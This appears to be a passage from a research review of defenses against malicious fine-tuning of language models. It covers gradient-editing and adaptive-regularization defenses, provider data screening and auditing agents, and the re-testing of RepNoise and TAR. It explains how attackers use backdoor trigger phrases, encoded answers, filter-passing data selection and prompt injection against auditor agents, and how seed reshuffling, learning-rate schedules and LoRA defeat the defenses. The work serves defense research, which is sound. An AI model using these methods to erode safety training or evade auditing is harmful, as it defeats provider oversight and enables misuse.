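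Yi and colleagues did not test the defense above a 25% share of harmful data, although they measured the conflict between gradients up to 100%. Their measure was cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. It was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 at a 25% share and −0.16 when every example was harmful. The trend supports their explanation of why mixing fails, but the conflict is small. Even at −0.16, removing the conflicting part shortens the user's gradient by only about 1.3%. The model still learns nearly everything the harmful data teaches, so the defense, even with help from the added safety training, depends on the small part it removes containing almost everything that affects refusal. The results suggest that this holds for moderate shares of BeaverTails data, but whether it holds for an entirely harmful upload is an open question.

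### Adaptive regularization: tightening when risk rises

A provider could also hold the model close to its starting point only when the data looks dangerous. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use this loss:

(1 − β) × (loss on the user's data) + β × (KL divergence from the original model)

The weight on staying close to the original model is β = 0.1 + 0.8s, where s is a risk signal between 0 and 1. Fitting the user's data counts nine times as much as staying close to the original model when s is 0, and one-ninth as much when s is 1.

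The signal can come from a simple classifier or from a separate language model acting as a judge. The classifier uses the original model's internal activations from just before the model would start to answer a prompt, and it adds no measurable training time. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, scores answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and adds about 18% to training time.

Goel and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test requests, so this should be close to the worst case for an undefended model. For their fixed constraint, they used the first-token method described above.

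| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Adaptive regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

The adaptive version stayed within about three and a half points of the starting rate on every model, while Lisa ended between 63% and 69%. But the fixed constraint alone prevented most of the damage, so the adaptive signal accounts for only the last few points of improvement, and for none on Llama 3.2 3B. The adaptive version was also usually somewhat safer than the fixed one on four test sets other than the one used for training.

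The difference between the two defenses was clearer after training with a secret phrase. On four of the five models, attack success rates when the phrase was present were 21% to 46% with the fixed constraint and 4% to 18% with adaptive regularization. The fifth model, Phi, barely learned the phrase even without a defense. The fixed constraint's rates are much higher than the 10.9% and 1.9% that Qi and colleagues reported on older models with fewer examples.

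It is less clear how much of this comes from adapting. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained on the same 300 examples with a heavy fixed penalty, keeping β at 0.9 throughout. The attack success rate was 9.3% for Qwen2.5 3B and 6.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, practically the same as with the adaptive version. This makes sense because entirely harmful data should keep the risk signal high throughout training. Adapting should help when a customer's data is harmless and a heavy penalty would interfere with learning the task, but the comparisons on ordinary tasks don't include the heavy fixed penalty.

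The team also mixed harmful examples into Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, at shares from 1% to 9%. Attack success rates were 63–95% with ordinary fine-tuning, 3–12% with the fixed constraint and 1–9% with the adaptive one. None of these rates rose steadily with the share of harmful examples. The attack already succeeded 70–93% of the time on undefended models at a 1% share, so these tests don't show how the defenses respond as the attack goes from weak to strong. The tests also omit shares between 9% and 100%, which include most of the range where SafeInstr and Lisa failed.

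Models trained with the adaptive defense did slightly worse on ordinary instructions than undefended models. When a judge compared the models' answers with reference answers, the defended models had a lower win rate in 21 of 25 comparisons. The average drop was about two percentage points, which a provider might well accept.

Goel and colleagues tried four learning rates spanning a factor of 1,000 on Qwen2.5 3B. The adaptive version kept the attack success rate low at all of them, while the fixed constraint failed badly at the higher ones. Results were similar with LoRA and with full training. The provider of a fine-tuning service can refuse to offer high learning rates, so the weakness of the fixed constraint matters mainly if users can choose the rate.

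### Longer training

The number of epochs is a setting that services do let users change. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three models on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate after 5, 10 and 20 epochs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 1.5%:

| Defense | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
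|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

BackdoorAlign ties refusals to a secret trigger, which the provider then adds to users' prompts. DeepAlign is the paper's name for a method by Qi and colleagues. All four defenses weakened steadily on all three models. DeepAlign was the most resistant, but after 20 epochs the attack success rate against it was between 25% and 30% on each model.

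Training on harmless data also raised the attack success rate, but more slowly. For Llama with DeepAlign, the rate rose from 10.8% after 5 epochs of database queries to 25.0% after 20, almost as high as after the malicious training. However, the database set has tens of thousands of examples, so each epoch involves far more updates than an epoch on 100 harmful examples.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Goel and colleagues, whose fixed constraint held the same model to 4.3% after 20 epochs on three times as many harmful examples. Differences in training settings and in the models used to judge harmfulness may explain part of the gap. The two teams may also have tested different defenses. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepAlign as the constraint on the first tokens, but the formula they give belongs to another method from the same source, which teaches the model to recover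 by training it on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues themselves found that a model trained this way was still vulnerable to malicious fine-tuning. If DeepAlign is the recovery method, its decline isn't evidence against the first-token constraint. Zhang's and Goel's teams were also both comparing older defenses with their own, so their scores for the older ones deserve some caution.

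There is in any case a reason to expect erosion from defenses that edit the gradient. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound for updates that are exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient. With step size η, update direction g and a constant L for how sharply the safety loss can curve, one step can still increase the safety loss by up to

(L/2) η² ‖g‖²

The safety gradient gives the slope of the safety loss only at the model's current position, and every step moves the model to a place where the slope is slightly different. Each step can therefore increase the safety loss a little, and these increases can add up over thousands of steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small enough step size keeps the total low, but an attacker who can choose the number of steps can raise it by training for longer.

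The paper's own defense, safety-preserving fine-tuning, is similar to SafeGrad. It computes the safety gradient from a single refusal. When that gradient conflicts with the user's update, the method removes about ten of the gradient's main directions from the update. After 5 epochs on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 1.9% on Llama 3.1 8B, 24.0% on Mistral 7B and 12.4% on Qwen2.5 7B, each within half a percentage point of the model's rate before fine-tuning. MMLU scores matched those from ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports that the method also resists longer training.

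After training on school mathematics with this defense, Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. It is not obvious why, since the method only removes parts of the user's update and never trains on refusals. The paper notes that some harmless examples push in the same direction as safety, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised the rate to 29.4%.

### Attacks aimed at the constraint

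Constrained fine-tuning hardly restrains the model after the fifth token, so an attacker who knows about the defense would look at the later tokens. The defense relies on the model continuing a refusal once it has started one. The models Qi and colleagues examined did this, but the user's data can still change the later part of an answer. Their three malicious datasets all followed attacks from 2023, before the defense existed, and none targeted the later tokens. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Kazdan and colleagues report an attack designed to get around protection of the opening tokens, with success rates of 57% on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku.

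Strengthening the constraint at every position would close the gap, but would also make it harder for customers to teach the model anything new. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead chooses which tokens to constrain by their identity rather than their position. It compares an aligned Qwen model with its base version on harmful questions, picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most and constrains those during fine-tuning. This method drops the assumption that safety ends after five tokens, but assumes that constraining a short list of tokens is enough to preserve it, and an attacker could study that list too.

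The obvious target in SafeGrad is the provider's safety data. The defense detects conflicts only with the examples it has, so harmful data unlike them might pass through unedited. Some evidence suggests that coverage matters less for SafeGrad than for SafeInstr. SafeGrad worked about as well with 20 safety examples as with 200. Zhang and colleagues found that the main directions of the safety gradient from one example largely overlapped with those from a whole batch, and their defense used a single generic refusal, not specifically related to the harmful examples, to stop an attack. Refusals on different topics may therefore rely on many of the same internal mechanisms.

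But those harmful examples were not written to avoid a conflict. The two teams also disagree about harmless data. Yi and colleagues measured almost no conflict, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that mathematics and programming data often conflicted with safety. If ordinary customer data sometimes causes a conflict, the provider can't treat one as a sign of malice, and an attacker can imitate a wide range of normal-looking gradients.

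Adaptive regularization depends most heavily on its risk signal, which an attacker could try to keep low. Goel and colleagues held β at 0.1, its value when the risk signal is zero, and the attack success rate on the 300 harmful examples exceeded 89%. An attacker who kept the signal at its minimum would therefore face almost no defense. The team did not test such an attacker, but two of their experiments used data that should produce a fairly low risk signal.

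One attack trained the models on 100 examples of an obedient identity, none of which contained a harmful request. The attack was weak in these experiments, with success rates of only 4% to 23% without a defense. Still, adaptive regularization reduced those rates only modestly on the two Qwen models, from 22.8% to 16.0% and from 20.7% to 15.8%.

With the adaptive defense in place, Phi's attack success rate was 19.0% after ordinary training on school mathematics, compared with 1.7% after training on 300 openly harmful examples. Both Qwen models were also less safe after the mathematics training than after the harmful training, but the two Llama models were not. The mathematics runs probably involved many more updates, which may explain some of the difference. Still, one would expect this pattern from a defense that loosens its limits when the data looks harmless.

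Goel and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the harm from an inaccurate risk signal is at most proportional to the signal's average error. They also report that both versions of the signal have rank correlations of about 0.95 or higher with human ratings. However, they measured these correlations on standard collections of harmful requests. An attacker would choose examples on which the error is large, and a low average error on standard collections does not rule out such examples.

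The classifier that uses activations seems easier to mislead than the judge, because it processes only the prompt of each training example, not the answer the model is learning to give. The team acknowledges that the classifier may be brittle on unfamiliar data and miss subtle harm. The judge evaluates the model's own answers, so it could detect a change in behavior that the prompts don't reveal. But it evaluates answers only to prompts in the training data, which the attacker chooses.

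## Screening in fine-tuning services

The defenses covered so far allow a suspicious training run and try to limit its effect on the model. A provider can also look for signs of an attack and refuse to train the model or to host it after training.

A fine-tuning provider can screen for misuse at several stages. Before training, it can inspect the submitted data. During training, it can test whether the model is becoming more likely to answer harmful requests. It can then test the finished model before giving the customer access. The model stays on the provider's servers, so every request and answer passes through the provider's systems. The provider also knows something about the customer, such as a payment method and earlier uploads, and can ask for proof of identity before accepting a job.

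### Current practice

OpenAI, whose service Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023, is winding down self-serve fine-tuning. Since May 7, 2026, OpenAI has accepted jobs only from organizations that had fine-tuned before, and since July 2 only from those that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. These customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which it plans to do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14. OpenAI gave no reason for the decision in its notice to developers.

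As of June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* described a test of the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories caused the block.

The guide doesn't mention a check of the training data, but customers have run into one. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected clean data as an "unsafe training file". In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model trained on a dataset passed the safety test, but a later model trained on the same dataset failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since rolled out a fix. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify these complaints, but they suggest that its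 checks sometimes stop honest customers.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, as of November 2025, describes two checks for OpenAI models that customers tune on Azure. Before training, the service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and withholds the model if too many of its answers are harmful in those categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. None of the four categories obviously covers fraud or hacking.

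Amazon's cloud business, AWS, focuses more on how customers use a model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of June 2026, AWS may run classifiers on requests to, and answers from, models fine-tuned on Bedrock, its service for models from several developers. AWS looks for repeated violations and can suspend customers who don't respond to its questions. A fine-tuning job can also fail if automated tests find that the model's answers break the original developer's terms.

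Google still offered tuning for its Gemini models in July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. In its December 2025 overview of the service, Google Cloud described ways for customers to evaluate a tuned model's quality but did not mention safety screening, though Google may still screen jobs. According to the same overview, a training set for Gemini 2.5 Flash can contain up to 10 million text examples. Human reviewers could not read nearly that many, so any screening at that scale would have to be automatic.

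None of these documents gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so customers and outside researchers can't tell from them how well the checks work.

### The arithmetic of a data filter

Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 examples and 100 of them (2%) are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful examples removes 95 and leaves 5. If the filter has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it discards 49 of the 4,900 benign examples. The model then trains on 4,856 examples, of which about 0.1% are harmful.

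Real filters can be less accurate. The moderation model that Huang and colleagues checked would, at its measured error rates, miss about 8 harmful examples in this upload and discard about 178 benign ones. The few harmful examples left among nearly 5,000 would probably still do much less damage than the original 100.

False alarms fall mainly on text that resembles harmful text, which some customers need most. Losing 1% of their data this way can do more damage than losing 1% at random, which most customers could spare. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, February 2025) describes a job that failed because Microsoft's check found violence in the training data. Ayala's organization was building a classifier and considered those examples essential. Microsoft had already allowed the organization to modify the content filters on deployed models, but that permission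 didn't cover the check before training. The check may well have been right that the text was violent, but it couldn't take the text's purpose into account.

The calculation also assumes that every harmful example has the same 5% chance of getting through. The 95% catch rate is an average over a test collection that wasn't written to fool this filter. An attacker can test candidate examples against the filter, or against a similar one, and submit only those that pass. At a 5% pass rate, 2,000 candidates would yield the 100 examples the attacker wants. The filter then catches none of them and still discards 49 benign examples.

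Choosing only examples that pass screening can weaken an attack, because those examples may be milder and teach the model less, but this does not reliably protect the model. An attack published in October 2025 got past two data filters and two defensive training algorithms.

Feedback from the provider makes it easier for an attacker to select data that passes the filter. When Microsoft rejects a dataset, it tells the customer which kinds of harm it found and doesn't charge for the failed job. This is fair to honest customers, who need to know what to fix, but it also gives an attacker free information about the filter. A provider could limit the number of rejected uploads per account, which would rarely inconvenience honest customers.

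### Harm that no single example shows

Per-example screening judges each training example or output separately, so it can miss harm that exists only in the combination. For example, a bank might train a model on 5,000 of its past loan decisions. Every refusal has a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, but the bank has refused every applicant from one district. A reviewer who reads the decisions one at a time would approve every example, and the model would learn to discriminate by district.

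The same thing can happen to a model's refusals because training adds up the effects of all the examples. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 5,000 examples pushes the model's tendency to refuse up or down by one unit. If the directions are random, most pushes cancel out, and the total is typically about 71 units (√5,000). If every example pushes down, the total is 5,000 units. Each push is the same size in both cases, so a threshold on the size of individual pushes can't separate the two datasets.

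*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-Tuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) argues that screening training examples one at a time cannot detect attacks in which each example is harmless on its own.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) reproduced eight published attacks and ran the training data through OpenAI's moderation model, which found nothing harmful in most of the datasets. For one attack, they hid ten attack examples among 990 from HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers. The moderation model flagged none of the ten, although it flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage about the fear of death.

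The ten examples trained the model to adopt the obedient identity from Qi and colleagues' experiments, so they contained no harmful text for the moderation model to detect. Their effect can be recognized only by considering what the fine-tuned model would learn from them.

A provider can ask another language model that question. Egler and colleagues had a small model read each dataset in chunks of 100 examples and copy out any that looked like an attempt to override the safety training. Another model then summarized these findings. This check exposed the ten hidden examples, which an auditor sampling a few lines at a time had tended to miss. It could still miss a pattern spread so thinly across a large dataset that it doesn't stand out in any chunk.

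### Auditing the finished model

The summaries are one part of a larger system that Egler and colleagues call an auditing agent. The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that investigates a fine-tuning job with a set of tools and then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. It can read training examples, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, and run code. It can also run Qi and colleagues' standard test of harmful instructions, or adapt that test to what it has found in the data.

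Adapting the test matters because a fine-tuned model may misbehave only when the attacker prompts it in a particular way, for example with a secret phrase. An auditor that has read the training data can find such a phrase and try it. It can also learn a code from the data, ask the model a harmful question in that code, and decode the answer.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They made eight using the published attacks, all of which had got past the existing safeguards, and five using benign datasets. For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the percentage of the 160 audits in which the agent flagged the malicious model, at three false-alarm rates.

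| Tools available to the auditor | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmfulness test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus dataset summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

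The first row is closest to what OpenAI and Microsoft say they do with finished models, although their tests differ from this one. Testing with a fixed list of harmful requests missed about four-fifths of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Access to the training data helped mainly when the auditor could adapt the test to what it found there.

The paper's headline result, a 56.2% detection rate at 1% false alarms, rests on very few benign cases. The 1% is one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five models. Even if the audits were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 5%. Raising the threshold enough to avoid the one false alarm reduces detection to 6.2%. The version without summaries and code depends less on the exact threshold, so a provider might reasonably prefer it.

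Some false alarms were also arguably correct. The model trained on texts in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens safety training too. Egler and colleagues count both datasets as benign because the customer would have meant no harm, but a provider might still want to know that the models had become less safe. A capable auditor can also cause a false alarm by jailbreaking an ordinary model and blaming the fine-tuning.

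With all the tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught each attack in at least some audits. It was least successful with a model trained only on number sequences written by another, misaligned model. These sequences contain no visible hint of an attack. The agent also had more trouble with a code disguised as ordinary English than with simple letter substitution.

Repeated audits detect more attacks. In another experiment, ten agents audited the same model, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. With access only to the training data and the two models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, and the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so eleven agents would add roughly a tenth to the cost of a job, which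 is affordable for a commercial service.

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are malicious. At the headline rates, audits would catch five or six malicious jobs and flag about 100 honest customers, so about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. A provider could not reasonably ban customers on that basis, but it could audit the hundred or so flagged jobs more thoroughly or have people review them, which would be impractical for all 10,000.

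These tests fall short of the standard from computer security, because none of the eight attacks was designed to evade an auditing agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they warn that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Such an attacker could look for training data that the auditor can't interpret, or include text that tells it to disregard any suspicions. The auditor is a language model reading untrusted material, so it may be vulnerable to the kind of prompt attacks that Nasr and colleagues used to break other defenses. Egler and colleagues have released the agent, so other researchers can test it against attacks designed to defeat it.

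### Monitoring use and limiting repeated attempts

A provider can still detect an attack that gets past the audit once the attacker starts using the model. If the provider sees a customer's model repeatedly answer harmful requests, it can shut the model down, even if the training data looked harmless. AWS describes this kind of monitoring for Bedrock. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* refers to safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring, though not specifically for fine-tuned models.

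A classifier that judges each exchange separately has the same weakness as a data filter. If fine-tuning has taught the model a code, the requests and answers may look like nonsense or harmless text. But the provider has also seen the training data, so an auditor that worked out the code could pass it on to the system that monitors the model's use. Egler and colleagues left monitoring to future work, and their detection rates don't show how much monitoring would add.

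Privacy commitments limit how closely a provider can monitor its customers. AWS states that no human reviews customers' requests or the models' answers and that Bedrock doesn't store them. AWS can still notice a customer who repeatedly triggers its classifiers, but if it later discovers a new kind of attack, it has no old conversations to search. Microsoft keeps only the verdict of its safety evaluation, not the data behind it. Customers with confidential documents have good reasons to want such terms, so a provider that monitored more strictly would lose some business.

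The customer's identity matters because a rejected attacker can try again. If audits catch an attack 56% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who submits it three times has an 82% chance of getting at least one model through. Banning the account after the first detection prevents further attempts only if the attacker can't easily open another account. OpenAI has incidentally made opening one harder on its own service by turning away new customers, although an attacker could still use an existing customer's account.

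Checks at different points can also catch attacks that the others miss. Li and colleagues tested attacks and defenses from different phases of fine-tuning against each other and found that a defense from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. An attacker facing a data filter, an audit and a monitor needs a single dataset that passes the filter and the audit and still produces a model that is useful while monitored. This should be harder than beating any one check, but multiplying their miss rates would not give a reliable combined rate, because a well-chosen disguise may work against all three.

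A company that publishes a model's weights can test the model before release and ask people to identify themselves before they download it. After that, it can't apply any of these checks or correct a mistake. A fine-tuning provider that learns of a new attack can improve its filter, audit its customers' models again and withdraw the dangerous ones. When OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 in January 2027, customers' fine-tuned versions will shut down on the same schedule, including any malicious ones that OpenAI's checks missed. A malicious model made from downloaded weights will keep working for as long as someone has a copy.

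## Re-testing two defenses for open weights: RepNoise and TAR

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control of them, so any protection against malicious fine-tuning has to be built into the weights beforehand. Such protection would also help if someone stole a closed model's weights.

No defense of this kind can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a new model without safeguards. Developers can realistically aim to make fine-tuning attacks require a lot of compute. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, consider a defense viable if breaking it would take more training steps than the attacker can run. They also want the defended model to keep its capabilities, stay trainable on harmless tasks and resist harmful examples that the developer didn't have. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for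 Open-Weight LLMs*, plan for an attacker who can run 1,000 to 5,000 steps but doesn't have a significant fraction of the compute that pre-training took.

Both teams reported strong results and released their code and defended models. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used these releases in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to rerun the attacks with small changes, most of which required no knowledge of how the defenses worked.

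### RepNoise: replacing information with noise

As a model processes text, each layer passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. Rosati and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the activations for harmful text largely intact and only routes around them, so an attacker can quickly bring the harmful behavior back. Their method, RepNoise, is meant to remove the underlying information. It trains an aligned model further to minimize

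S + αN − βH

S is the model's ordinary loss on harmless text, and keeping it low protects the model's capabilities. N measures at each layer how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. H is the loss on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely. The constants α and β set the weights of the last two terms.

The noise term is the main innovation. Later layers can only use what earlier layers pass on, so if every harmful text produces activations that look like the same noise, later layers can't determine what the text was about or which answer fits it.

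Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, at three learning rates, and a classifier scored the harmfulness of its responses from 0 to 1. The undefended model's average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model's ended between 0.08 and 0.13. The defense lowered MMLU accuracy only from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks about as well as the original. The defense also worked when the attack data covered kinds of harm, such as violence and breaches of privacy, that the defensive training had left out.

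A version without the noise term mainly changed the last layers, and its score after the strongest attack was 0.77, no better than without a defense. RepNoise itself was also less effective when the team froze the ten earliest layers during defensive training. The score after the weakest attack was then 0.73 instead of 0.08.

The paper reports that higher learning rates, more data, or harmful examples from a different dataset could still defeat RepNoise. After the defended model had learned one of the five harmless tasks, the weakest attack produced a score of 0.27, and the paper cautions that more harmless training might undo the defense.

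### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues used their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly to keep Llama 3 8B from providing expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They measured that knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover related expert knowledge rather than the most dangerous details. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%.

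TAR starts with a safeguard, similar to RepNoise, that pushes the activations for hazardous text toward fixed random vectors while preserving performance on other text. This step reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back up to 61.6% on average.

The next stage trains the model against simulated attacks. Its objective has two levels, one for the attacker and one for the developer:

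- **Inner level:** θ′ = attack(θ), the weights after a short fine-tuning attack that starts from θ.
- **Outer level:** choose θ to minimize λ₁ · E[T(θ′)] + λ₂ · R(θ).

E averages over a set of simulated attacks. T penalizes what the attacked model can do with hazardous text, and R penalizes the loss of ordinary capabilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two penalties. T depends on the weights after the attack, but the developer can change only the weights before it.

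For example, suppose two candidate models both score 25% on the biosecurity questions. After the same simulated attack, the first scores 60% and the second 30%. A test before the attack can't tell them apart, but T is lower for the second, so training moves the weights toward that model.

For biosecurity, each round of training works as follows:

1. Run simulated attacks, drawn from six types, for 64 steps each.
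2. At points along each run, calculate T on hazardous text that the attack didn't train on.
3. Use the gradients of T at the attacked weights, together with the gradient of R, to update the original weights.

The team repeats this for 750 rounds. Calculating exactly how a change in θ affects the outcome of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so step 3 uses an approximation that treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

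The team first tried a version of T that made the attacker's loss as large as possible. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but it was low again later in the attack. The final version of T instead rewards high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With this version, the simulated attacks eventually made no progress at any of their 64 steps. Longer simulated attacks also gave longer protection, so a developer can gain some robustness by using more compute.

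### What the original TAR tests found

The first version of the paper reported tests with up to 28 attack configurations and resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version uses 26 configurations for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects, with 500 steps by default. The configurations differ in data, learning rate and its schedule, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), batch size, and whether the attack changes all the weights or uses LoRA.

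After the 26 biosecurity attacks, the TAR model's average accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier method tested. TAR also kept average accuracy below 29% in chemical security and cybersecurity. But the biosecurity model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's protection varied against LoRA, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, and against some learning rates absent from its training. The defense was weaker in these cases because the six attacks simulated in its biosecurity training all updated every weight, at one of two learning rates.

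The average barely reflects the LoRA weakness because only two of the 26 biosecurity attacks used LoRA. Suppose 24 attacks leave accuracy at 33% and the two LoRA attacks restore it to 65%. The average is about 35%, but an attacker who uses LoRA gets 65%. Qi and colleagues made this objection to the first version, in which two of the 28 configurations used LoRA. Attackers can choose their method, so the worst result is more relevant to security than the average.

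The team did repair a known weakness. An attack that trained on harmless and hazardous text in separate phases had broken an earlier version of TAR, raising accuracy to 58.7%. After the team included a similar attack in the simulations, the attack raised accuracy to only 29.7%. The team expects that future work could fix the other gaps in the same way, but the developer of a published model has to find them before release.

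TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks on a version trained for this purpose, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested RepNoise on Llama 2 this way. Its attack success rate rose from 18.8% to 74.5%, so the protection Rosati and colleagues had measured didn't hold for this dataset and these settings.

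### Rerunning the attacks with small changes

Qi and colleagues used the official defended models and mostly stayed within the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed the defenses could resist. They also checked their work with the teams behind both defenses. For RepNoise, the table shows harmfulness scores, and the undefended model scores about 0.7 after an attack. For TAR, it shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions, and the undefended model scores about 70%.

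| Change | Defense | Before the change | After the change | Knowledge of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data, worst of five runs | RepNoise, two higher learning rates | 0.10–0.13 | Almost the undefended score | None |
| Shuffled data, worst of five runs | TAR, three attacks | About 25%, 25% and 45% | Above 60% in all three | None |
| Standard training code | RepNoise | 0.08–0.13 | Same as undefended | None |
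| Gentler learning-rate schedule | TAR | About 25% | Mostly recovered, in every run | Helpful |
| Chat format, full answers scored | First TAR model, no attack | 24% | Above 45% | None |
| Training on harmless data | RepNoise | 0.05 before training | Much of the harmful behavior returned | None specific to RepNoise |
| Training on harmless data | TAR | 28% before training | Mostly recovered | Some |

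**Random seeds and shuffling.** Fine-tuning normally presents the examples in a random order set by a number called the seed. The original RepNoise code had shuffling turned off, so every repetition of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, so Rosati and colleagues had reported them accurately. But the worst runs at the two higher learning rates removed nearly all the protection. The same happened with TAR. Attackers can therefore run the same attack a few times and keep the model that answers best, without understanding either defense.

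Next, the researchers replaced the RepNoise team's training program with a widely used public one, keeping the attack data and main settings the same. The attacks became more consistent, and the defended model ended up as vulnerable as the original model. The team's program had probably weakened the attacks by computing the loss on the prompts and on padding (filler that makes examples equally long) as well as on the harmful answers. Some of the training therefore went into predicting filler.

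Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test set appeared in the data for the defensive training and the attack. This overlap could have helped either the defense or the attack. When they repeated the test with separate sets, the defended and undefended models again did about equally badly. Standard training code also made attacks on TAR generally more stable and successful.

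The change to the learning-rate schedule came from studying how TAR worked. When Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss during two of the failed attacks, it shot up in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that the rest of the attack couldn't repair it. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar early explosion with their first choice of T and had changed the penalty partly for that reason.

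If the protection depends on large early updates, an attacker can start with small ones. The researchers designed a schedule that started with small updates, increased them, and then reduced them toward the end. The loss fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy every time, using about as much compute as before. The researchers used their analysis to design this schedule, but similar ones are common in ordinary training, so an attacker who knew nothing about TAR could easily have used one. LoRA, which Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported as a weakness, also broke the defense in the new tests.

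### Questions in a different format

The change of prompt format needed no fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test gives the model a plain question and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the next token. The first TAR model scored 24.0%, about what random guessing would score. Adding only the usual start-of-text marker raised this to 39.8%.

The researchers then put the question in Llama 3's usual chat format. The model tended to reply in sentences rather than start with a letter. Scoring by the most likely letter gave an accuracy of 35.4%, but accuracy was above 45% when GPT-4o or a person read the full reply and picked out the answer. Scoring by letter had therefore missed about ten points of the model's hidden knowledge.

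Letter scoring can understate an undefended model's knowledge too. With the start marker in place, switching to the chat format lowered the original Llama 3's score from 73.2% to 50.2%. A low score on one version of a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model may have it but not express it in the form the test requires.

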